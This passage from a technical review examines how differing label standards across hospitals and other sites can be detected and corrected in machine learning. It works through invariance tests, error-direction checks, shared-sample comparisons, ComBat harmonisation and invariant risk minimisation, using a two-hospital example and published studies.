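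The score can also cause a false alarm. In the earlier example, a scan appearance meant a 50% chance of disease at one site and 75% at a second, where the disease was more common, and both sites labelled everyone correctly. A model that doesn't know the site gives all patients with this appearance the same score, but their odds of having the label are three times as high at the second site. In the regression, this difference in prevalence would look like a difference in labelling. Tests based on a model's errors have the same problem.

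### Applications to machine learning

Psychologists have adapted invariance testing to models that infer traits such as personality from text or video. *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine-Learning Measurement Bias* (Tay, Woo and colleagues, 2022) defines measurement bias as a difference between groups in how a trained model functions. A model is biased if it gives different scores to people from different groups who have the same "ground truth", or if it is more accurate for one group than another.

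They suggest four ways to look for it:

- comparing scores among people with the same ground truth
- comparing the distributions of scores in groups with matching ground truth
- comparing accuracy between groups
- testing whether one regression line relates scores to ground truth equally well in every group

In practice, ground truth is a recorded label, such as a score on a personality questionnaire. Tay and colleagues say that this label can be wrong, and they list differences in ground truth between groups as a possible source of bias. But they treat the label as correct in their four tests, so the tests can't show that its meaning has changed.

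In the two-hospital example, a model that is given the site and reproduces each hospital's labelling rule would pass all four tests. A model that outputs every patient's true severity would fail and be wrongly classed as biased, because its average output among patients labelled ill would be 0.80 at A and 0.41 at B. The averages differ because B's label includes milder cases.

In *Measurement Modeling of Predictors and Outcomes in Algorithmic Fairness*, Kraus and Kern (2024) used factor models to build better inputs and labels. They combined several indicators of health, or of healthcare costs, into an estimate of the underlying quantity. Then they compared a single measurement model for everyone with separate models for Black and White patients.

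In their simulations, the single model produced better-calibrated risk scores than separate models did, and its advantage grew with the difference between the groups. Separate models gave both groups the same average, which erased a real difference. Standardising each hospital's data separately carries the same danger, since it can remove a true difference in illness along with any difference in recording. However, the simulated indicators worked the same way in both groups, so the single model was correct by construction. The simulations therefore don't show which approach would be better if the indicators had different meanings.

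With real data on about 48,000 patients, the choice between a single model and separate models made little difference. The mean squared error for Black patients was 1.005 with the single model and 1.008 with the separate ones. Black and White patients with equal risk scores were similar on three of six health indicators, including kidney function, but still differed on the other three. Kraus and Kern advise against choosing between the two approaches by statistical fit alone, and in their data both fitted the cost indicators about equally well.

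The application closest to comparing sites treats each social media platform as a group. Ikram and Haig (2026), in *Is the Platform Part of the Measurement?*, propose a way to check whether a classifier's "negative" or "positive" means the same thing on Twitter/X, Reddit, YouTube and Quora. Researchers would first see whether the labels differ between platforms for comments on the same event. They would then compare the labels with human labels on each platform, test for invariance, and adjust for how soon after the event people commented. If enough of the measurement is invariant, they would put the platforms on a common scale.

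The researchers blame the platforms only if a second classifier, trained differently, shows the same failure of invariance. The anchors are 15 events in British economic policy, above all the mini-budget of September 2022. These anchors are weaker than vignettes because different people write different comments on each platform. Anyone using them has to assume that average opinion of each event is the same on every platform. If Reddit's users really disliked the mini-budget more, the adjustment would remove that difference too.

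Ikram and Haig have not yet applied the full procedure to real comments, but they have simulated how ignoring the problem could distort an index of public opinion. They gave every platform the same true opinion over 60 days but a different way of turning it into labels. Over 500 runs, an index that averaged the labels got the sign of public opinion wrong on an average of 13.8 days, compared with 0.8 days for an index that corrected for each platform's way of labelling.

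The corrected index had an unrealistic advantage because it used the true measurement rules, which researchers would normally have to estimate. The size of the error also depends heavily on the settings. When the starting opinion was slightly negative instead of slightly positive, the simple average made no sign errors. Real platforms can also be comparable. Ikram and Haig cite a 2023 study of 120 people's Facebook posts and text messages, in which six of eight language models agreed with the people's own reports about equally well for both kinds of text.

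### Do comparisons need invariance?

Some psychometricians reject the rule that a measure must pass an invariance test before researchers use it to compare groups. Full invariance almost never holds exactly, and an average difference can be meaningful even if it varies from question to question, just as a drug can have an average effect even if it helps some patients more than others. The usual corrections for non-invariance depend on assumptions that researchers can't test with only a few questions, such as whether one question differs a lot between groups or all of them differ a little. Dropping the questions that fail may also change the construct. If researchers removed blood pressure from a sepsis score because hospitals differed on it, the new score would measure something narrower.

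Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) go further in *Against the Mainstream*, arguing that failed tests can be an arithmetical artefact of different group averages on scales with a fixed top and bottom. If nearly everyone in one country chooses the highest answer, the answers can't vary much, and the questions seem less closely related even if people understand them well. The same could happen to a rare yes/no label in an ordinary factor model, which is a good reason to use a logistic or threshold model instead.

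Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues had already replied to an earlier version of this critique in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, calling several of its main arguments conceptually and statistically incorrect. Part of the dispute is over whether a person's values cause their answers or the answers together define the score. Invariance tests assume that the values cause the answers, so they make sense for kidney injury, which exists whether or not anyone codes it, but not for conviction, which a verdict creates.

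Raykov (2024), in *Measurement Invariance is Not Sufficient for Meaningful and Valid Group Comparisons*, adds that passing the test doesn't guarantee a valid comparison. The doctors who each followed their own hospital's threshold are a simple example, since they all looked perfect. Ikram and Haig likewise treat the result as "diagnostic, not a licence" to pool data.

The objection is stronger for surveys than for training labels. A survey researcher can average many questions and compare whole countries, so one odd question may do little harm. A classifier usually learns from one label, so differences in that label's meaning don't average out, and it scores individual patients. A developer whose label fails a well-anchored test therefore has good reason not to treat the sites' labels as interchangeable, even if the test doesn't show which site's rule to prefer.

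## Can differing label meanings be detected from a model's errors?

A developer without vignettes, chart reviews or any other anchor can still study models' errors. The usual score, the AUROC, won't reveal a difference in thresholds, because it depends only on how a model ranks the patients at one hospital, and moving that hospital's threshold doesn't change the ranking. In the two-hospital example, the pooled model has an AUROC of 1 at each hospital, although A and B would label 25.8% of patients differently.

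Noisy inputs lower the AUROC but don't make it more useful for detecting a difference in label meaning. Suppose the input is an imperfect measurement of severity. Models trained at hospitals A and B will both give higher scores to patients with higher measurements. They rank patients identically and always have the same AUROC as each other, so swapping them between hospitals would seem harmless if judged by AUROC alone.

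Something similar can happen with real images. Rafferty and Rajan chose each network's cut-offs using images from its training source, then applied them unchanged to images from other sources. One network trained on Stanford's chest X-rays had a higher AUROC on the Spanish collection PadChest than on Stanford's own images (0.88 against 0.82). But its average specificity fell from 56% to about 10%, so it marked most negative images as positive. A model with a good AUROC can therefore still give poor yes-or-no answers. The fall in specificity isn't evidence that the labels differed, because differences in the images or in how common the findings were could have caused it.

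The 2020 chest X-ray study could not have detected a pure threshold difference either, such as one hospital labelling milder cases as ill. Cohen and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, which does not depend on a model's cut-off. Before comparing predictions, they also reset each model's cut-off to suit the test labels, which would hide such a difference.

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that averages can hide failures in particular groups of patients. For example, the pooled model's average accuracy can look fine even though all its errors fall on A's patients between the two thresholds.

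### Which way do the errors go?

Ianatchkova combines three checks. First, she trains a classifier to predict which site a case came from, using only the inputs. If its accuracy on new cases is near 50%, the classifier has detected no difference between the sites' inputs. Second, she compares the share of positive labels at each site. Third, she trains a model at each site, tests both models at both sites, and looks at the direction of their errors.

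She summarises the direction with a number called net direction. If $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer and $Y$ is the label at the site where she tests it,

$$\text{net direction} = P(\hat{Y} > Y) - P(\hat{Y} < Y).$$

This is the rate of over-prediction minus the rate of under-prediction. For yes/no labels, we can add the cases that both the model and the site call positive to each term, which gives

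$$\text{net direction} = P(\hat{Y} = 1) - P(Y = 1).$$

Net direction is the share of patients the model classifies as ill minus the share the site labels ill. A model trained at site A estimates how A would have labelled site B's patients, and net direction compares that estimate with B's labels.

This helps answer the administrator's question from the two-hospital example, whether B has sicker patients or a lower threshold. If B has a lower threshold, A's model classifies 50% of B's patients as ill while B labels 75.8% of them ill, so net direction from A to B is −25.8 percentage points. B's model classifies 75.8% of A's patients as ill while A labels only 50% ill, so net direction from B to A is +25.8 points. The signs differ because each model applies the threshold of the hospital where it was trained. If B has sicker patients instead, A's model classifies 75.8% of them as ill, as B does,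 and net direction is zero both ways.

The table adds three versions of the example. Severity and the input are otherwise unchanged. The site classifier is the best possible one, tested on equal numbers of patients from each hospital.

| What differs at B | Site classifier's accuracy | Labelled ill at B | Net direction, A to B | Net direction, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold is −0.7 instead of 0 | 50% | 75.8% | −25.8 | +25.8 |
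| Patients are 0.7 sicker | 64% | 75.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Patients are 0.7 sicker and the threshold is 0.7 | 64% | 50% | +25.8 | −25.8 |
| Scanner makes everyone look 0.7 healthier | 64% | 50% | −25.8 | +25.8 |
| Patients are 0.7 sicker and the scanner makes them look 0.7 healthier | 50% | 75.8% | −25.8 | +25.8 |

Comparing label rates can miss a difference in thresholds, as the third row shows. Both hospitals label 50% of their patients ill, because B's patients are sicker but its threshold is stricter. Net direction still reveals the difference in thresholds.

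The fourth row shows how a change in the way disease appears can mimic annotation shift. Both hospitals use the same threshold, but A's model rates B's patients as healthier than they are and misses many cases. The site classifier gives some warning, because the inputs differ. In the last row, B's patients are sicker but its scanner hides the difference, so the inputs look identical and the site classifier gives no warning. Every number matches the first row, because the two versions produce exactly the same combinations of inputs and labels at both hospitals. No test that uses only inputs and labels can tell them apart, however much data it has. An exact cancellation like this would be a coincidence, but a partial one could still mislead.

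### What the thesis found

Ianatchkova simulated 5,000 patients at each site, with noisy inputs and simple logistic regression models. When only the threshold differed, the site classifier stayed near chance and net direction went strongly opposite ways. As she varied B's threshold, net direction ranged from about −0.35 to 0.50. The thesis reports that with B's threshold at −0.7, A's model over-predicted at B and B's model under-predicted at A. This must be a mistake, because B labels more patients ill at that threshold and the X-ray results below show the opposite pattern.

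Sicker patients alone produced only a small net direction, but with noisy inputs it is not exactly zero, because a classifier trained where illness is common will call more of the doubtful patients ill. With the simulation's noise and patients who are 0.7 sicker at B, the best possible classifiers would have a net direction of about −0.02 from A to B and +0.06 from B to A. A slightly lower threshold at B would look much the same. Ianatchkova likewise found that small threshold differences could be confused with differences in patients.

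She then tried the method on hip X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a research collection with Kellgren–Lawrence grades. She trained neural networks on 4,708 images and tested them on 1,008. Both "sites" used the same images, but site A counted a hip as arthritic from grade 2 and site B from grade 1. The site classifier scored 0.51, as expected with identical images. Net direction was 0.12 for A's model at A, −0.02 for A's model at B and 0.18 for B's model at A.

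The signs fit the prediction, but the fall from 0.12 to −0.02 comes entirely from the change in labels. A's labels marked about 7% of hips as arthritic, so a net direction of 0.12 means that A's model marked about 19%. At B the same model gave the same answers for the same images, while the share labeled arthritic rose to about 21%. A model that guessed at random would have shown the same 14-point fall. The other transfer is more informative. B's model marked about 25% of the hips, 6 points more than A's model, so it had learned a somewhat broader rule, but this gap is smaller than the 14-point gap between the labels.

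The baseline of 0.12 also makes the signs hard to interpret. Ianatchkova attributes this baseline to the shortage of positive cases or the placement of the cut-off, and advises comparing other values with it rather than with zero. In another condition, she lowered B's threshold and removed 80% of its grade 0 hips. Net direction was −0.24 from A to B and 0.09 from B to A. She counts the opposite signs as evidence for annotation shift, but 0.09 is below the baseline, so under the comparison she advises, B's model did not show the expected upward move.

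The site classifier also had trouble detecting a change in patients. When Ianatchkova removed most of the grade 0 hips without changing the threshold, the share of arthritic hips rose from about 7% to about a fifth, but the classifier scored only 0.53. A score near chance is therefore weak evidence that two hospitals have similar patients. When she blurred B's images and reduced their contrast, the classifier scored a perfect 1.0. Net direction stayed positive both ways, so the image changes didn't mimic annotation shift, although in her simulations a change in how disease appeared partly did.

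Scans from real hospitals will often resemble the blurred images more than the identical ones, since a network can identify the source of a chest X-ray almost perfectly. Ianatchkova suggests transforming the inputs to remove the differences between sites and then repeating the checks. In one simulation, she did this by deleting a feature she knew to be irrelevant to the disease. With real scans, nobody knows in advance which differences are irrelevant, and removing a difference in how disease appears may also remove the signs of the disease.

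She also tested only threshold differences. If the hospitals defined sepsis differently, B might call some patients ill whom A would call well, and call an equal number well whom A would call ill. The share of positive labels would stay the same. If B's model learned this rule and the hospitals had similar patients, net direction would be zero in both transfers, however many patients the hospitals disagreed about. Counting false positives and false negatives separately would show that the models were making many mistakes, but not why.

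### General tests for shift

Statisticians have developed more general tests for differences between two datasets. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues, 2022) presents DetectShift, which needs labelled cases from both sites. It tests for differences in the inputs, the labels, the inputs given the label, the labels given the input, and the inputs and labels together.

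The method measures each difference by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are identical. The total divides exactly into a part for the inputs and a part for the labels given the inputs:

$$\text{KL}_{X,Y} = \text{KL}_X + \text{KL}_{Y \mid X}.$$

DetectShift trains classifiers to guess which site a case came from, uses them to estimate the total divergence and $\text{KL}_X$, and subtracts $\text{KL}_X$ from the total to get $\text{KL}_{Y \mid X}$. To test whether chance could explain the result, it replaces the second site's labels with random draws from a model of $P(Y \mid X)$ and recalculates $\text{KL}_{Y \mid X}$ many times. If the real value is larger than nearly all the recalculated ones, the sites probably differ in $P(Y \mid X)$.

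However, a difference in $P(Y \mid X)$ is concept shift, which can have causes other than annotation shift. In experiments with photographs and product reviews, Maia Polo and colleagues changed how common each class was without changing what the labels meant, and their test correctly detected a difference in $P(Y \mid X)$. The test that Dolin and colleagues describe for a change in the relation between inputs and labels also cannot isolate annotation shift. It assumes that the inputs are unchanged, and the possible causes they list include new medical guidelines, shifts in clinical practice and changes in how common the outcome is.

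In the experiment with photographs and reviews, the distribution of inputs given the label, $P(X \mid Y)$, stayed the same. Checking whether it changes can't distinguish prevalence shift from annotation shift when a label divides a continuous scale. If hospitals A and B both call patients ill from severity 0, and B's patients are 0.7 sicker on average, the patients labelled ill have an average severity of 0.80 at A and 1.11 at B. $P(X \mid Y)$ differs even though both hospitals follow the same rule.

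Maia Polo and colleagues also applied DetectShift to Brazilian credit records, where the label was whether someone would be 30 days late with a payment within the next three months. From February 2020, as the pandemic approached, a larger share of the total shift came from the labels and from their relation to the inputs. The team suggests that banks had helped customers by offering longer payment periods and lower interest rates. Longer payment periods may have changed what "late" meant, because some payments that would once have counted as late no longer did. Lower interest rates could also have helped more people pay on time, which would be a real change in behaviour, and DetectShift can't tell these two explanations apart.

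Some methods need no labels from the new site. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes one that first checks whether the new site's images, or an existing model's outputs on them, differ from those in a reference set. If they do, the method estimates how common the disease is at the new site and resamples the reference set to match. It reports a prevalence shift if this removes the difference, and otherwise a covariate shift, meaning a change in the images caused by, say, different scanners or a different mix of men and women. It also checks whether both shifts are present.

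With 500 test images, or 250 examinations for mammograms, the method correctly identified an average of 91% of prevalence shifts, 87% of covariate shifts and 75% of mixtures. Roschewitz and colleagues created these shifts by resampling public datasets, so they knew the right answers. They had no category for annotation shift, which a method without the new site's labels could not detect. In the two-hospital example, it would report no shift because A and B have identical inputs. But if it finds no difference in the patients or images and one hospital labels far more people ill, a difference in labelling becomes a more likely explanation.

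Models trained at other sites can provide another clue. Cohen and colleagues found pairs of models that agreed closely with each other but scored badly against the test labels. This might mean that the test site uses the label differently from the sites where the models were trained. But an unfamiliar scanner could also cause both models to make the same errors.

### Asking every site to label the same cases

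A more direct test is to give every site the same cases and compare the labels. Differences between patients or images then can't explain a disagreement. If hospitals A and B both label 200 randomly chosen patients from the two-hospital example, we expect about 52 disagreements, with B labeling the patient ill and A labeling the patient well each time.

McNemar's test uses only the disagreements and checks whether they split evenly. If the hospitals had the same standard and disagreed only through random mistakes, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of all 52 going the same way would then be less than one in a quadrillion.

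Real raters make random errors, which add disagreements in both directions. The table shows the expected results for 200 cases if each doctor's answer is wrong by their own hospital's standard for a random 10% of patients.

| | B says ill, A says well | A says ill, B says well |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds of 0 and −0.7, no errors | 52 | 0 |
| Same threshold, 10% errors | 18 | 18 |
| Thresholds of 0 and −0.7, 10% errors | 55 | 14 |
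| Thresholds of 0 and −0.1, 10% errors | 24 | 17 |

Errors alone produce 36 disagreements, so a large number of disagreements doesn't mean that the hospitals have different standards. A split of 55 to 14 would still be extremely unlikely by chance, but a split at least as uneven as 24 to 17 would occur about a third of the time. Detecting a threshold difference that produces such a small imbalance would take far more cases, or a sample with more borderline patients.

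Researchers can measure random error by secretly showing some cases twice. A doctor who errs on a random 10% of patients would give the same answer both times for 82% of them. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, included 80 such repeats. One annotator gave the same label both times on 61 of them, and the other did so on 67. The first annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, which gives no sign that their standard shifted. The second changed two to "annoying" and none away from it, which is too few changes to tell whether theirs did.

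The second annotator's standard may still have changed between sessions. Within one group of papers, this annotator called 5.6% of items annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which the annotators labelled on a later day, after the team had analysed the first. If two hospitals each labelled a shared sample in a single session, months apart, a change like this could look like a difference between the hospitals. Having several raters at each site work over several sessions would make that less likely.

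### Eight experts and the same eyes

Campbell, Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues (2016) ran a test of this kind in *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity*, a study of an eye disease of premature babies. "Plus disease" is a sign of severe illness in which the retina's blood vessels are abnormally wide and twisted, and "preplus" is a milder form. The researchers asked eight experts to classify the same images, in one set of 100 and another of 34, and compared their answers with a reference diagnosis based on three graders and the original eye examination. Agreement ranged from 80% to 94% in the larger set and from 29% to 79% in the smaller one.

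Campbell and colleagues ordered the images by severity and found that each expert leaned consistently towards milder or more serious diagnoses. The experts seemed to see the same range of severity but divide it at different points, much as A and B do. The order came from the experts' own average ratings, so it wasn't an independent measure of severity, but random errors would not have produced such consistent leanings. Different thresholds may not fully explain the disagreement. *SmartPlus*, a later paper on a computer method for scoring the disease, attributes it partly to differences in how experts interpret the width and twisting of the vessels.

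These were differences between individuals, and all eight had more than ten years' experience with the disease. If two hospitals each ask one doctor to label a shared sample, a clear difference in the labels may reflect only a difference between the two doctors.

When doctors have labelled different patients, researchers sometimes use a model's score as a common scale for comparing their labels. *Variability in Plus Disease Identified Using a Deep Learning-Based Retinopathy of Prematurity* (Choi, Brown and colleagues, 2020) reports a model's scores, on a scale from 1 to 9, for 168 eyes in which 11 examiners had diagnosed plus disease. The median was 8.5, but the scores ranged from 1.1 to 9.0. One examiner routinely diagnosed plus disease in less severe cases than the others, and the severity at which some individual examiners diagnosed it also varied.

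Hanif, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Learning for Multicenter Collaboration in Ophthalmology*, extended the idea to 5,245 patients at seven institutions. Among eyes that doctors had diagnosed as having no plus disease, severity differed between institutions, which could mean that the doctors used different thresholds. But the institutions also differed in how severe the disease was overall, and sicker patients raise the average severity within a diagnosis even where the threshold is the same, as with the averages of 0.80 and 1.11. Hanif and colleagues had also trained the model on the institutions' own diagnoses, so its severity scale was not independent of the labels they were comparing. Having doctors at every institution diagnose the same images would avoid the problem of differing patients and would not need a model.

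### What a shared sample leaves out

The choice of cases can bias the test. Suppose disease looks paler on B's scanner and B's radiologists have learned to allow for this. If the shared images all come from A, B's radiologists may make the same allowance and call too many patients ill, even though both hospitals follow the same standard on their own images. Taking half of the images from each hospital and analysing the halves separately would help reveal this bias.

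A random sample of charts may include too few cases of a rare label. Toronto's children's hospital coded kidney injury in 0.3% of admissions, so 200 random charts would probably contain at most one coded case. A better sample would include many children with high creatinine levels, but the share of disagreements would then apply only to those children, not to all admissions.

A shared sample also tests only the steps that people repeat on it. If coders in Toronto and at Stanford read the same charts, comparing their codes can reveal whether they apply different rules, but not whether doctors in the two hospitals write different notes about similar children or order different blood tests. In the German study of sepsis, the word "sepsis" appeared nowhere in the records of about half of the patients who met the criteria. Coders at two hospitals could agree perfectly about such records even if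 the hospitals recorded very different shares of their true cases.

The problem is worse for labels that come from events, such as arrests. Police in Memphis and Nashville can't both respond to the same assault and independently decide whether to arrest someone. Researchers could give officers from both cities the same written descriptions and ask what they would do. They might learn from the answers whether the officers have different ideas about when an arrest is justified, but not whether victims call the police, a patrol is nearby or anyone finds the offender. Prosecutors in two counties could also review the same case files and say whether they would bring charges, but the files would contain only cases in which the police had already gathered some evidence.

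## What can harmonisation repair?

Comparing labels on a shared sample can show that two hospitals apply different standards, but it doesn't make their records consistent. Most harmonisation methods don't either, because they adjust inputs such as scans and blood tests and leave the labels unchanged. They can remove the effect of a different scanner. Whether that helps depends on why the sites differ, and sometimes it creates a conflict between labels that were consistent before.

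### Making measurements alike

ComBat, one of the most widely used methods, began as a correction for gene expression data, in which samples from different laboratory batches give slightly different readings. Researchers later adapted it to brain scans from several sites, as *Replicability of Functional Brain Networks* recounts. In the version that *ComBat‐Predict Enhances Generalizability of Neuroimaging Models to New Sites* sets out, a measurement $M$ of brain region $g$ in person $j$ at site $i$ follows

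$$M_{ijg} = \alpha_g + V_{ij}\beta_g + \gamma_{ig} + \delta_{ig}\,\varepsilon_{ijg}.$$

$\alpha_g$ is the overall average, and $V$ contains characteristics the researcher wants to preserve, such as age and sex. The site adds $\gamma$ to every measurement and multiplies the remaining variation $\varepsilon$ by $\delta$.

The correction has three steps. The first subtracts the average and the effects of $V$, then divides by the overall standard deviation. The second estimates $\gamma$ and $\delta$ for each site and region, pulling each estimate towards the site's typical value so that a small site doesn't get an extreme correction by chance. The third subtracts $\gamma$, divides by $\delta$, and adds back the average and the effects of $V$.

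Two sites can have different averages because of their equipment or because of their patients, and the method can't separate these causes unless $V$ accounts for the patients. *ComBatLS* warns that ComBat methods preserve only the characteristics that researchers specify in advance. The table gives results for ComBat on three versions of the two-hospital example, with nothing in $V$ and equal numbers of patients. It shows how many of B's patients a model trained at A would misclassify, judged by B's labels.

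| What differs at B | Wrong before ComBat | Wrong after ComBat |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner makes everyone look 0.7 healthier | 25.8% | 0% |
| Threshold is −0.7 instead of 0 | 25.8% | 25.8% |
| Patients are 0.7 sicker | 0% | 25.8% |

In the first row, ComBat removes exactly the right difference. In the second, the measurements already match, so it changes nothing. In the third, it raises A's measurements by 0.35 and lowers B's by 0.35, although both were correct. A's patients now count as ill at 0.35 or above, and B's at −0.35 or above, so the hospitals appear to have different thresholds when they have the same one.

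Adding the diagnosis to $V$ to protect real differences in illness would damage good data in the second row. B's label includes milder cases, so B's patients have lower average severity than A's within each diagnosis. ComBat would treat this difference as an effect of B's scanner and raise B's measurements by about 0.42 relative to A's, even before the scaling step. The gap between the thresholds would shrink from 0.7 to 0.28, but only because identical patients would now have different inputs.

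Diagnosis codes can be inputs too. In *SMI*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2026) represent each code by combining it with its broader categories, so a rare form of diabetes shares most of its representation with other forms. This method made patient records from different hospitals more alike than a standard language model did. It would help a model that reads codes, but it wouldn't change how readily doctors at each hospital record the diagnosis the model has to predict.

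### Features that hide the site

Developers can also train a neural network to remove information about the site from the data. One part of the network turns each input into a set of features, and a second part predicts the site from them. Training rewards the first part when the predictions are wrong. Features with the same distribution at every site are called site-invariant, and developers hope that a classifier trained on them with one site's labels will work at the others.

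*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple case in which this fails. At one site, inputs lie between −1 and 0 and are positive above −0.5. At the other, they lie between 1 and 2 and are positive below 1.5. A single rule, "positive between −0.5 and 1.5", classifies every case correctly. Adding 1 to the first site's inputs and subtracting 1 from the second's leaves both sets spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the values no longer show which site they came from. But the first site's positives are now above 0.5 and the second's are below it. For every value, any rule is now right at one site and wrong at the other, so the two sites' error rates add up to 100%.

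With site-invariant features, some error is unavoidable whenever the sites have different shares of positive labels, because any rule marks the same share $p$ of cases positive at both sites. Hospital A labels 50% of its patients ill, so the rule's error there is at least $|p - 50\%|$. Hospital B labels 75.8% ill, so the error there is at least $|p - 75.8\%|$. The two errors therefore add up to at least 25.8%.

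This is the same minimum as for two hospitals with different thresholds and identical patients, but here it also applies if B's patients are simply sicker, when an ordinary model could have been right about everyone. Zhao and colleagues prove a more general bound of this kind. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods which align features and minimise error at one site are "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ.

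Bouaziz and Chebouba's training made the source of chest X-rays harder to identify but did not come close to hiding it. They also checked whether the training improved diagnosis. They froze the network, trained a linear pneumonia classifier on the NIH labels and tested it on images from the Kaggle competition. They ran each version three times.

| Network | Average AUROC on Kaggle images | Standard deviation |
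|---|---|---|
| Trained only on everyday photographs | 0.674 | 0.015 |
| Also trained on unlabelled NIH and Stanford X-rays | 0.780 | 0.020 |
| The same, with training to hide the source | 0.724 | 0.096 |

Almost all of the benefit came from training on X-rays from two sources. Hiding the source seems to have made the results less stable, though the lower average could be due to chance, since there were only three runs. On Stanford's images the average rose from 0.731 to 0.800, but that test contained only eight positive cases. Bouaziz and Chebouba claim only that they reduced the leakage of site information, and a more flexible classifier might have detected more leakage.

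Their method also did not change the labels. The pneumonia label was positive for 0.9% of the NIH training images, 2.4% of Stanford's and 32% of Kaggle's. Even if the network had removed all information about the source from its features, the classifier would still have learned the NIH's version of pneumonia, and any yes/no rule based on those features would have had error rates on the NIH and Kaggle images that added up to at least 31%.

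### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) instead requires that the features a model uses predict the label equally well at every site, even if they are more common at some sites than others. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues explain the idea in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) with photographs of cows and camels. Suppose 80% of the cows stand on green pasture in one country and 90% in another. The link between grass and cows varies, so a model should ignore it and rely on the animal's shape, which identifies a cow in both countries. Mixing all the photographs together discards the information about which links vary.

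Let $\Phi$ be the function that turns an input into features. IRM looks for a $\Phi$ for which one classifier has the lowest possible loss at every training site. With the log loss, this requires

$$P(Y=1 \mid \Phi(X)=h,\, S=A) = P(Y=1 \mid \Phi(X)=h,\, S=B)$$

for every feature value $h$ that occurs at both sites.

No features satisfy this condition in the two-hospital example. Any $\Phi$ sorts patients into groups that share a feature value, and because A and B see identical patients, each group has the same make-up at both hospitals. Their labels differ only for patients between the thresholds, whom B labels ill and A labels well. If a share $m$ of a group lies between the thresholds, the group's rate of positive labels is higher at B by $m$. The condition therefore holds only if $m$ is zero in every group, which is impossible because every patient belongs to a group and 25.8% of patients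 lie between the thresholds. Even a $\Phi$ that ignores the input fails, because it puts all patients in one group, whose rate of positive labels is 50% at A and 75.8% at B.

A developer who used the practical version of IRM might not notice. Because the exact problem is hard to solve, Arjovsky and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty. If $f$ is the model's score in log-odds and $L_s$ is its average loss at site $s$, training minimises

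$$\sum_s \left[ L_s(f) + \lambda \left( \frac{\partial L_s(w f)}{\partial w}\bigg|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right],$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty checks only whether multiplying all the scores by a common factor would reduce the loss at a site.

Suppose a model gives the patients between the thresholds a log-odds score of 0, a probability of 50%, and is certain and correct about everyone else. Multiplying that score by any number leaves it at 0, so the penalty is zero at both hospitals. A probability of 50% also gives the lowest total loss when both hospitals count equally. The method would therefore produce the same mixture of the two definitions as ordinary training on equal numbers of records from each hospital.

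The exact condition also has a gap, because it compares only feature values that occur at both sites. If each hospital's scanner leaves an unmistakable trace, a model can keep that trace in its features, so that no feature value occurs at both hospitals. It can then learn both hospitals' rules and still satisfy the condition. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves a related result for linear features. With too few training sites, features that depend on the site can satisfy the condition at every training site and give a lower loss than the best invariant predictor. IRM is better suited to labels that mean the same thing everywhere, where the problem is a misleading clue such as grass.

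### Rebuilding labels from measurements

If sites have kept the measurements behind their labels, a developer can replace the labels with new ones made from those measurements. In the two-hospital example, anyone with the severity scores could apply a single threshold to every patient, whether A's, B's or a third one. A developer can similarly relabel kidney injury from laboratory results, which agreed much better between Toronto and Stanford than the diagnosis codes did.

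Relabelling patients with a single threshold requires the original test results, in comparable units, from tests that the sites ran in similar ways. It leaves out patients who were never tested and ignores anything the doctor knew that the result doesn't show. Somebody also has to choose the threshold, but that choice is explicit, whereas a model trained on pooled diagnoses learns an unstated mixture of the sites' criteria.

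Conversion often works in only one direction. A site that recorded Kellgren–Lawrence grades for each hip can produce a label for "grade 1 or higher" or "grade 2 or higher". A site that recorded only whether each hip was grade 1 or higher can't produce the second label, because its grade 1 and grade 2 hips look the same in the database. The two sites can then share only the broader label, even if doctors would prefer the narrower one. Similarly, a court database that lists each arrest and its outcome can support a definition of reoffending based on either arrests or convictions, but a list of convictions can't support the one based on arrests.

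### Translating between coding systems

When only codes are available, researchers can use a crosswalk, a table that matches the codes in one system to those in another. In *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026) had to build their own. They trained a model on the blood tests of 3,905 Munich patients with multiple myeloma or ovarian cancer to predict which of 162 complications doctors would newly record within two years.

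The team wanted to test the model on American data, but the labels were German diagnosis codes. Germany and the United States have modified the international classification separately, and no official crosswalk connects the two versions, so the team matched the codes by clinical review. It then tested the model, without retraining it, on MIMIC-IV, a hospital database from Boston, and on CoMMpass, a registry of people newly diagnosed with myeloma. The table gives AUROCs for groups of related codes.

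| Complication | Munich | MIMIC-IV | CoMMpass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney disease | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Metastatic disease | 0.73 | 0.67 | No equivalent |
| Bacterial infection | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Fungal infection | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

CoMMpass had no equivalent for metastatic disease or for myelodysplastic syndromes, a group of bone marrow disorders, so the team could not test either there. A crosswalk needs a counterpart for every label, and it loses any distinction that one of the systems doesn't make.

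A correct match between two codes also doesn't mean that hospitals use them equally often. Lübberstedt and colleagues point to rules that make secondary codes for pathogens compulsory in one system and optional in the other, and to different payment incentives. These differences could explain why predictions of infections deteriorated most. The team also lists differences in how the systems subdivide kidney disease, yet predictions of kidney disease transferred fairly well. One reason may be that a patient counted as positive in the test if any code in the group appeared, so a disagreement about the exact type of kidney disease didn't affect the result.

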